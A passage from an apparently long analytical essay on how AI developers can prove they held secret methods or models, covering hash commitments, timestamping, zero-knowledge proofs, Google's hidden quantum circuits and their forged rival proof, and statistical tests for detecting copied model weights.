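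Calvin and Leung report that in 2018 secrecy orders covered 5,792 patent applications across all technologies, more than at any time since the Cold War. They don't say how many were about AI. Britain has a similar law. The US government can also use a patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can claim only reasonable payment.

A patent application would have been a poor choice for Yampolskiy's lone inventor, who wanted to hide the system's existence from security agencies.

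### Three scenarios from 2020

When Calvin and Leung wrote, the largest AI companies were collecting patents while publishing much of their research and giving away software. Publishing attracted researchers, and free tools attracted customers to the companies' cloud services. The patents were mostly meant to deter lawsuits, because a company that sued a rival could expect to be sued in return. A senior patent lawyer at Google described this in 2013 as "mutually assured destruction".

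Calvin and Leung described three ways this might develop, which they offered as illustrations and not as forecasts:

- **Continued openness.** The fear of countersuits keeps the peace, and researchers who want to publish go to companies that let them.
- **Lawsuits and secrecy.** One large company breaks the peace (they suggested IBM, which had many AI patents and a struggling core business). Others retaliate, and companies stop publishing, partly because a paper about a model could help prove that it infringes a patent.
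- **Patent pools.** Companies license their patents to one another. They could also attach ethical conditions, such as refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons.

The outcome was a mixture of the first two. Developers became more secretive, but there was no patent war. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. The best-known lawsuits between AI developers, brought by xAI and Apple against OpenAI, are about trade secrets. Some developers remain fairly open, particularly those that release their weights. DeepSeek, for instance, published an account of how it trained R1. There is little sign of a patent pool among frontier developers, and without one nobody can test whether its ethical conditions would work.

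A change in the business probably drove companies into secrecy, rather than lawsuits, the cause in Calvin and Leung's second scenario. In 2020 a company could publish a model's design and earn money from the computers that ran it. Now the model is the product, and explaining how to make it helps competitors sell the same thing.

### Anagrams

A developer that prefers secrecy to a patent may still want to prove later that it had an idea first. Seventeenth-century scientists had the same problem. In 1610 Galileo sent correspondents a scrambled sentence about Saturn and revealed the solution in November. That December he sent another about the phases of Venus and revealed its solution three weeks later. If someone else had announced either discovery before he revealed the solution, he could have unscrambled the sentence to show that he already knew.

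In a 1675 book, Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuu*, an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The phrase states what is now called Hooke's law, which describes how springs stretch. According to BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, Hooke printed his anagrams himself because he had come to distrust the Royal Society's system for registering discoveries.

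Anagrams had two weaknesses. A reader might solve one and take the discovery, and Biagioli points out that sending an anagram to more people strengthened the claim but also raised this risk. The same letters could also spell more than one sentence. Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a line of Latin about two moons of Mars. An unscrupulous author could have waited to see what others discovered and then chosen a solution to match. In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis called for a standard that would give each cipher only one possible reading.

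### How a hash commitment works

Cryptography has solved both problems. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-3-512, for example, always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash.

To commit to a document *m* without revealing it, a developer does the following:

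1. It chooses a long random string *r* and keeps it secret.
2. It joins *r* and *m* together and computes the hash *c* = H(*r*‖*m*), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. It publishes *c*.
4. When it wants to prove what it knew, it reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute H(*r*‖*m*) and check that the result is *c*.

The random string *r* prevents guessing. Suppose the document describes a training recipe, and a rival can guess everything except three settings, each with a thousand plausible values. That leaves a billion possible documents. Without *r*, a computer could hash them all in minutes to look for a match. If *r* consists of 256 random bits, the rival would also have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, or about 10⁷⁷, for each document, which is infeasible.

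The hash function needs two properties. First, it must be practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same hash. Otherwise a developer could prepare two such documents and later reveal whichever turned out to be right, as with an ambiguous anagram. For a sound 512-bit function, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Second, the hash must reveal nothing useful about *m* while *r* is secret. This requires more than preventing recovery of the whole input, since a function could do that and still leak the document's first line.

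The length of *r* also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the developer could later claim that the last few characters of *r* were the beginning of the document.

The method works for a file of any size. If the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, their SHA-3-512 hash is still only 64 bytes.

### Proving the date

A hash contains no date, so someone other than its owner must be able to confirm when it existed. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), by two researchers at the American laboratory Bellcore, describes a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Its customers would have to trust it with their secrets. If they send only hashes, the service learns nothing about the documents, and it can add the date, sign the result and send it back without storing anything. But a dishonest service could still collude with a customer and sign a false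 date.

Haber and Stornetta's first solution was to link the timestamps in a chain. When customer number *n* sends in a hash *yₙ*, the service signs a certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here *t* is the time and *ID* identifies the customer. The link *Lₙ* contains the previous customer's details and a hash of the previous link, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. The service can't simply backdate a document to last month, because last month's customers already hold certificates that don't refer to it. It would have to invent a chain of false customers long enough that even the most suspicious investigator would give up before checking it all.

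The second solution needs no central service. The document's hash unpredictably determines which *k* users have to sign and date it. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If half of all users are corrupt and *k* is 50, the forger has to try about 2⁵⁰ versions, or roughly a quadrillion.

Following a long chain is slow, so *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) arranged the hashes in a tree. Suppose a developer has 7,349 documents to timestamp. It hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 3,675 values (one hash has no partner and moves up by itself). It pairs these in the same way to get 1,838, then 919, and so on. After 13 rounds one value remains, called the root, and the developer publishes only that.

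To prove the date of one document, the developer reveals it along with the values it was paired with on the way up the tree. For 7,349 documents, there are at most 13 of these values, because 2¹³ is 8,192, and at 64 bytes each they take up at most 832 bytes. The checker hashes the document, joins the result to the first value in the right order, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining value to reach the root. If this root matches the published one, the document was in the tree. The checker sees none of the other 7,348 documents.

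Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a newspaper, since libraries worldwide would keep copies that nobody could alter. Surety, which Haber and Stornetta founded, later did this in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. People can now also put a root into a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and that is extremely expensive to rewrite.

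A hash function that seems secure can later be broken. The 1992 paper described one called MD4 as apparently "reasonably secure", and within a few years a cryptographer had found two inputs with the same MD4 hash. The paper proposed that, before the old function fails, the owner use a newer one to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. This corrected the 1991 paper, which had proposed renewing only the certificate. That wouldn't help, because someone who could produce matching hashes could attach an old certificate to a new document.

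### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses hash commitments on a large scale for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software, though not for its training methods. If the company published a flaw immediately, attackers could use it before anyone had fixed it. So Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash of each finding, tells the software's maintainers, and releases the details later. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 entries. The company had by then reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and it knew of fixes for 629.

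Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the document's fields, which include the affected project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. At first the public sees only the document's hash and a date. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic normally releases the document, and anyone can check it against the hash.

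The list of fields doesn't include a random string. This probably matters little when the document contains pages of technical description, because even someone who had found the same flaw would word it differently. Each finding also has an identifier with eight characters that look random, which would make guessing harder. But Anthropic records any unknown field as empty, and a document with few details would be easier to guess. Adding a proper random string would remove this weakness with almost no effort.

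The dates are a bigger weakness. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptic would therefore rely instead on the earliest copy of the hash that someone else saved. The page also lists a checksum for each dated version, which helps in the same way if an outsider has kept a copy.

A post on a public security mailing list shows that the ledger's website existed by May 23, 2026. In the post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an engineer with an Oracle email address told the list about the new page, which then counted 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. The post doesn't show which hashes were on the page. Anthropic could remove that doubt for future entries by putting them all in a hash tree and regularly publishing the root somewhere it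 doesn't control.

The ledger also shows that a commitment proves little about who was first. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the maintainers seemed to have fixed several flaws before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Garrity also counted ten findings that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, which was possible because a hash prevents its owner from changing a document but doesn't oblige them to reveal it.

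### What a dated hash proves

A dated hash proves that a particular text existed by a particular time, but not who wrote it, whether it is true, or whether the method it describes works. Linwei Ding could have hashed the notes he copied from Google, and the commitment would have been valid. Biagioli observes that Galileo could have sent out his anagram about Venus before finishing his observations, and used it to claim a discovery he had not yet made.

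Someone can also publish a thousand hashes, each for a different prediction about which training method will work, and later reveal only the correct one. A hash tree makes this easier because the public sees only one root. The length of a proof shows the maximum number of documents in its tree, which is 8,192 for a tree with 13 levels, but the same person may have published other trees. The best safeguard is a complete public list of commitments under the owner's name. Anthropic's ledger is fairly good in this respect because the company promises never to remove a hash and marks the ones it withdraws.

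Courts in several places accept this kind of evidence. Courts in the European Union presume that a timestamp from an approved provider shows the correct date and that nobody has changed the data since, unless the other side proves otherwise. In 2018, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's internet courts to accept electronic evidence verified by hashes, trusted timestamps or blockchains, if these can establish that it is authentic. Since 2017, US federal rules have let an expert certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, so the expert may not have to testify. They don't presume that a timestamp's date is correct, so a party may still have to explain to a judge why the timestamp is reliable.

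None of this wins a patent under a first-to-file system. A published hash also doesn't prevent a rival from getting a patent, because it doesn't disclose the invention to the public. Scientific credit may also go to whoever publishes first. After Neptune's discovery in 1846, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told John Couch Adams, who had predicted the planet's position but not published, that the discovery belonged to the man who had announced it.

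Dated hashes are more useful for defence, because a developer accused of stealing a method can use them to show that it already had the method. A company could record dated hashes of its training recipes the day before it interviews a rival's engineer. If the rival later sues, the company can reveal the relevant recipe and show that it predates the interview. The same records could support a prior-user defence, though the company would still need other evidence that it had used the method commercially.

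A dated commitment can also help a developer that sues over a trade secret. Defendants in such cases sometimes complain that the plaintiff described its secret only after seeing their documents, so that the description would match them. A developer that committed to its description before suing can refute this.

The evidence is stronger when it covers the work as well as the result. Bayer and colleagues recommended a linked chain for laboratory notebooks, where the order of the entries matters. A developer could add a hash of its experiment logs, including failures, to such a chain every evening. A thief who steals the finished recipe can hash it the same day, but can't produce dated records of the six months of experiments that led to it.

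To use any of these commitments, the developer has to reveal the document to someone. If it committed to each page separately, with a different random string for each, it can reveal only the pages in dispute. Even then, the rival's lawyers would normally see those pages. To prove something about a document without showing any of it to anyone, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof.

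## Proving that a secret system exists without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the idea in 1985. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) describes a version that two people could carry out with lockable boxes.

### Blum's locked boxes

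Blum's example uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a map of towns and roads. The puzzle is to find a Hamilton cycle, a round trip that visits every town exactly once. This can be extremely hard on a large map, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip.

Suppose someone (the prover) knows such a trip through 100 towns and wants to convince a sceptic (the verifier) without revealing it. They repeat the following round many times:

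1. The prover shuffles the towns and puts each name in its own numbered box. For every pair of these boxes, the prover prepares another box, which contains a 1 if a road joins the two towns and a 0 if not. The prover locks all 5,050 boxes.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the map or the trip.
3. If the verifier asks for the map, the prover opens every box, and the verifier checks that they describe the right map. If the verifier asks for the trip, the prover opens only the 100 pair boxes along it. These all contain a 1 and form a single loop through every town, but the names stay locked away.

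Someone who doesn't know a trip through the map can lock up either the true map or a false one with an easy trip, but each choice lets them answer only one of the two requests. Their chance of passing *k* rounds by luck is therefore at most 1/2ᵏ, or less than one in a million after 20 rounds. On a computer, encryption or hash commitments replace the boxes.

The verifier learns nothing about the trip, because the opened map is a shuffled copy of one it already had and the opened trip is a random loop without names. The verifier could fake a record of the whole exchange by choosing each request in advance and preparing the round to match. So the record won't convince anyone else, and the verifier can't use it to claim the discovery. A developer that wants to convince everyone would therefore have to repeat the exchange with every sceptic. Later methods choose the requests with a hash function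 instead of coin tosses, so that anyone can check one published proof.

Blum extended his method to any theorem with a proof written out in a formal logical system. The prover reveals only that they know a proof below a certain length. But "I have built an AI with human-level intelligence" is not a theorem, so Yampolskiy's inventor needed a different method.

### Yampolskiy's SuperCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to distinguish people from programs. Yampolskiy proposed a "SuperCAPTCHA" made of puzzles that only a person or a machine with human-level intelligence could solve. It requires so many answers so quickly that people couldn't supply them. His main example is a test that would take 50 billion hours of human effort but is completed in one hour. He put the world's population at 7 billion, so everyone alive would have had to do about seven hours' work in that hour.

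In another example, the system describes 100 billion random images in two minutes. Since nobody could read all the descriptions, human graders pick some at random and compare them with what a person would have written. If a fraction *b* of the answers is bad, the chance that *s* random checks miss every bad one is

(1 − b)ˢ

If 5% of the answers are bad, the chance that 60 random checks find none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so a few graders could do the job in an afternoon. Rarer mistakes require more checks. If 1% of the answers are bad, 60 checks find none of them 55% of the time, and it takes about 300 checks to bring that below 5%. This is not much of a weakness, because a system that describes 99% of images properly is impressive enough.

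A more serious problem is that the test isn't strictly zero-knowledge. Blum's verifier sees nothing they couldn't have made up, whereas Yampolskiy's graders see real answers from the secret system. A rival could distil a competing model from 100 billion good image descriptions. The labelled images would benefit the public, as Yampolskiy said, but the inventor would have given away much of what the system can do and kept only the design secret.

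The inventor might not stay hidden for long either. At 100 kilobytes each, 100 billion images total 10 petabytes, and receiving them in two minutes would take a connection of more than 80 terabytes per second. Yampolskiy assumed that the inventor could keep moving the software to faster hardware until it was quick enough, but a small team in a garage couldn't afford to do that.

The test is also out of date, because public models can now describe images in detail and write whole books, which was another of his example tasks. Anyone who can pay for enough computing power could pass, so passing in 2026 would prove only that someone has a large budget. They wouldn't even need their own model, because they could forward the questions to a commercial API, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did with their customers' requests.

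### Problems that nobody has solved

A better test today would use tasks that public models fail at but whose answers are easy to check, such as open problems in mathematics. Yampolskiy needed an enormous test and a short deadline to rule out human solvers, but people have already had decades to try to solve a famous open problem.

Checking a long proof used to take experts months, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Anthropic described how a team of AI agents, running on an internal model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens. Lean accepted the proof. A separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's standard library, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement might be worthless. Andrew Wiles had already proved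 the theorem in the 1990s, so this doesn't show that the model could discover something new.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography are better evidence of that. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points, and two American encryption standards use it to protect data against future quantum computers. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the company published four papers on November 30, 2026, with results that an unreleased research version of Claude had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that beats known methods on some of the underlying problems, though only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The other three strengthen the case for a slower kind of lattice cryptography.

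*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, giving outside experts two weeks to examine the work before it came out. A review group of 21 cryptographers found that the number of quantum operations needed to use the attack on today's encryption would be at least 302 digits long. The group expected the attack to improve but left open whether it would ever become practical.

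The papers reveal the mathematics and almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model. Four papers also give a distiller far less to train on than 100 billion answers would. But a proof doesn't show who wrote it, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word that a model found these results. A company could in principle hire brilliant mathematicians and credit its software.

In October, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. A secret team of people is unlikely to have solved that many problems, which is Yampolskiy's argument on a smaller scale. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish and may have tried thousands of other problems without success. The evidence would be more convincing if outsiders chose the problems, set a deadline and checked that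 public models couldn't solve them with a similar budget.

The weeks before Anthropic's announcement also showed how hard it is to keep a secret while experts check it. Rumours spread, including false ones that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. On November 29 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title without adding a random string. Someone had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

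### Google's hidden circuits

Blum's result implies that a developer could prove that it has a formal proof of a famous conjecture without publishing the proof. Google did something similar in March 2026, though its secret was a set of quantum circuits rather than an AI system. A quantum circuit is the list of operations that a quantum computer carries out.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported a much more efficient way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. Their attack needs about 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and up to 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long a computation takes. A suitable machine could find a key in minutes. No such machine exists, and the record in July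 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

Google's team had always published such circuits in full. This time it argued that attackers might use them, and that a fix would take years because everyone would have to replace their encryption. It didn't want to stay silent either, since people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off defending against it. A claim without evidence could also do damage, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to solve these problems. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to do the same.

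The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve, which the attack repeats 28 times. Google proved that it had a circuit for this step with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Each repetition needs roughly another 200,000 gates to look up values, so the whole attack takes about 81 million gates, within Google's limit of 90 million. Google also proved that it had a second circuit for the step, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

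To make the proof, Google wrote a program that takes a circuit, simulates it on 9,024 inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. It ran this program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program on a secret input and produces a short proof that the program gave the stated result. Google also published a hash of each circuit, so it couldn't switch to a different one later.

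The program generates the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. Google could have made trivial changes to a bad circuit and tried again with new inputs, but this wouldn't have helped much. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs has a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁰ of passing all 9,024 tests. One that fails on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack works even with occasional errors. Outsiders learned the circuit's size and two facts about its general design, which Babbush and colleagues thought would surprise nobody.

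### The forged proof

About two weeks later, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, from the security company Trail of Bits, announced a proof of an even better circuit. One of the company's researchers, Keegan Ryan, had found bugs in Google's checking program and written a circuit to exploit them, without making any quantum breakthrough.

Each operation in Google's format has a number for its type. The program didn't check that this number was one of the 18 it recognised, and Ryan found invalid numbers that made it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which can reset the qubit to zero. Erasing information this way saves a lot of memory, but real quantum operations can't do it because they have to be reversible.

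Ryan forged a proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when it actually used almost six million, and Google's own verification software accepted it. A quantum expert would know that zero is impossible, but Ryan could have forged a proof for a plausible number just as easily. Google has since fixed the bugs that allowed the forgery, and they didn't affect its scientific claims.

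The underlying cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had run as written, but the program was wrong. Google had turned off some safety checks, presumably because every extra check adds to the computation needed to generate a proof. As Trail of Bits put it, such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program, so a developer that kept its checking program secret as well would deserve less trust.

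### The rediscovery

Google's secret lasted about two months. On June 1, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published the full design and code for his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google, explained how this happened in a blog post the same day. The most demanding part of the step is a multiplication. Four months before publishing the proof, Google's team had published, for a different purpose, a way to do such multiplications with less memory. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) wrote that anyone could uncover the secret by reading the team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together". The team hadn't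 expected the secret to last the year.

Others then improved on both designs. By September, an open challenge described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced a circuit with fewer qubits and far fewer gates. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presents another, which needs about 45% less work than the limit Google gave for its second circuit. It also notes that Google's figures are upper limits, so the hidden circuits may be somewhat better than the published numbers. For the versions with the fewest qubits, and with slightly different ways of counting, the figures are:

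| Circuit for one step | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Trail of Bits (forged) | April | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | September | 1,162 | 1.68 million |

Google failed to keep its method secret, but it did get credit for the result. Schrottenloher's paper treats Google's result as the earlier one, and Gidney congratulated him on being the first to match it. If anyone disputes this, Google can release its circuits and show that they match the hashes. Schrottenloher also gave sceptics a working circuit to examine for themselves, which Google's proof could not provide.

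### The case against announcing a secret

Gidney had enjoyed the experiment, but concluded that "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons.

The first is that announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought an announcement could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. This probably matters less for frontier AI, where rivals already employ thousands of people to look for the same improvements.

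He also argued that people find a problem easier once they know it has a solution. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This seems to apply strongly to AI, where experiments are expensive and a company may abandon a promising method too early. A rival that knows the method works will keep trying. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, similarly argues that concealing a circuit while publishing its size is contradictory. The size gives competitors a target, as a benchmark score would for a hidden AI model.

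Gidney's last reason is coercion. A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret but reveals who has it, and therefore whom to threaten. Yampolskiy's inventor feared this. Taking credit for passing a SuperCAPTCHA under their own name would increase the danger, because the result would assure potential kidnappers that they had the right person. The inventor could instead pass the test anonymously and use a dated hash to claim credit later, once the secret no longer mattered.

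The secret lasted two months, but that is weak evidence for any of these reasons. By Gidney's account, the team had already published the main idea, and a better-guarded secret might have lasted longer. But Google had an unusually good reason to announce its discovery, because other people had to prepare for the attack. A developer that only wants credit or investors would run the same risks without that benefit, and announcing a lead might also make its rivals less careful.

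In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a similar secret without publishing a proof. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies confirmed on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Withholding these details gives competitors less to aim for than Google's figures did. It also means that anyone who doubts the companies has to rely on the US government, which a foreign rival may be unwilling to do.

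### Proving what a model computed

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle fix the SuperCAPTCHA's worst fault, which is that it gives away the answers. A developer would commit to its model's weights with a hash and let outsiders choose the problems. It would then run the model and prove that those weights had produced answers that pass the check, without revealing the weights or the answers to anyone else.

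The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, because the proof has to cover every step of an enormous calculation. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo introduced zkLLM, which could prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Without a proof, the pass takes about a second or less. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a single pass through a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than two days to prove, though less if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

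Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Newer systems are probably faster, but a frontier training run involves a huge number of far larger steps, so proving a whole run is probably still impractical. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm what a hidden model can do would spend much less by letting an evaluator such as AISI test it in confidence.

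Even if proving that a model produced certain answers took little compute, the proof would show only that the developer has weights that can produce them, and it would be just as valid if the developer had stolen those weights.

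## Proving that another developer's model is a copy

When a salesman takes a customer list to a competitor, the competitor soon starts calling the customers. Copied software may contain the original's mistakes. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a judge let the design-software company Autodesk sue its rival ZWCAD because ZWCAD's products allegedly had the same odd bugs. A stolen training method may leave no such traces. The method affects billions of weights that even the developer can't fully interpret, and a rival that discovered it independently could end up with a similar model.

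Courts sometimes infer copying from how quickly a competitor developed its technology. In the 2019 WeRide case, a judge granted the self-driving car company a preliminary injunction against AllRide, a competitor linked to WeRide's former chief executive. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The argument from speed would be weaker against a frontier developer, which already has capable models, thousands of staff and AI systems that write much of its code.

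An accuser has much better evidence if the rival reused the accuser's weights, because copied weights stay recognisably similar to the originals even after a great deal of further training.

### Fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that can identify it or its descendants. It arises without anyone planting it, so a developer doesn't have to plan ahead. (The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any method of verifying a model's identity or origin.)

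Part of the fingerprint exists before training starts, when the developer fills the model with random numbers. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained models 10,000 random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each model rated most likely to come next. An unbiased model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would rank each token first for about 0.002% of the sequences. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for as many as 10.2% of them, and different random numbers produced a different top token. These biases survive training, and the team used them to tell apart models that differed only in their starting weights.

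Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a simple fingerprint for anyone who has both models' weights:

1. In each layer, take the four matrices of the attention mechanism, which control how the model relates tokens to one another.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix. This gives four curves that run from the model's first layer to its last.
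3. Rescale each curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to match.
4. Correlate each curve with the other model's. A high correlation suggests a common origin.

The curves barely changed when other developers fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose). But the method reduces the millions of numbers in a matrix to a single number, and unrelated models can have similar curves. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the method gave high scores even to models developed independently.

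REEF, a fingerprint that compares models' internal activity instead of their weights, can also be misleading. Ruichong Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025) found REEF similarities above 0.8 between early layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which are unrelated. Models trained on trillions of tokens may learn to represent text in similar ways.

### A test of independence

A correlation of 0.9 means little unless the accuser knows how often unrelated models score that high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed a test that answers this with a p-value, the probability of so strong a resemblance if the models were unrelated. Its null hypothesis is

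H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

which means that the weights of the two models, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent. This is true if each developer started from its own random numbers, even if both trained on the same data.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these small processing elements, and their order is arbitrary, because a developer could shuffle them along with their connections without changing any of the model's answers. Two separately trained models have no reason to share an order, but a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's. With both sets of weights, an examiner can do the following:

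1. Take a layer from each model and list the weights that feed into each hidden unit.
2. Pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. For each pair *i*, find the difference *dᵢ* between the two units' positions, and calculate r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units.
4. Convert *r* into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

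*r* is 1 if every unit's best match is in the same position. It is close to 0 for unrelated models. A layer of the smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 hidden units, so chance would rarely produce an *r* above 0.03.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design, which made 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value |
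|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the previous version) | No | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma | Yes | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The last three values are the same because 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ is about the smallest number the software could represent. Llemma's origin was still detectable after its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, to the largest version of Llama 2.

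A thief can easily defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and shuffling the units must move both sets together. The examiner pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set's activity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test still worked after shuffling, and after the team replaced individual layers with new ones trained from scratch.

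The second test's result isn't guaranteed to be a valid p-value, though it behaved like one for 141 pairs of unrelated models. The team also trained two nearly identical models from different random starts and compared them at four stages. At the last stage, the second test gave 0.027, which is below the 0.05 threshold that many scientists use for significance. One such result in four comparisons isn't alarming, but it is a good reason for a court to require a far smaller value.

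Pruning, or cutting parts out of a model to make it smaller, also leaves evidence. Meta kept 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B in a version with one billion parameters, and Zhang worked out which ones by comparing the models' weights. He suspected that a thief could evade his method by training the copy further in a way that greatly changed its weights, but he hadn't tested this.

These tests need both models' weights. Anyone can compare two open-weight models, and Zhang's method takes under an hour on an ordinary PC. If the suspect's model is closed, the accuser first has to persuade a judge to order access. xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI ended before that stage.

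### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei said it had trained the 72-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips, which it sells as an alternative to Nvidia's. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which accused Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

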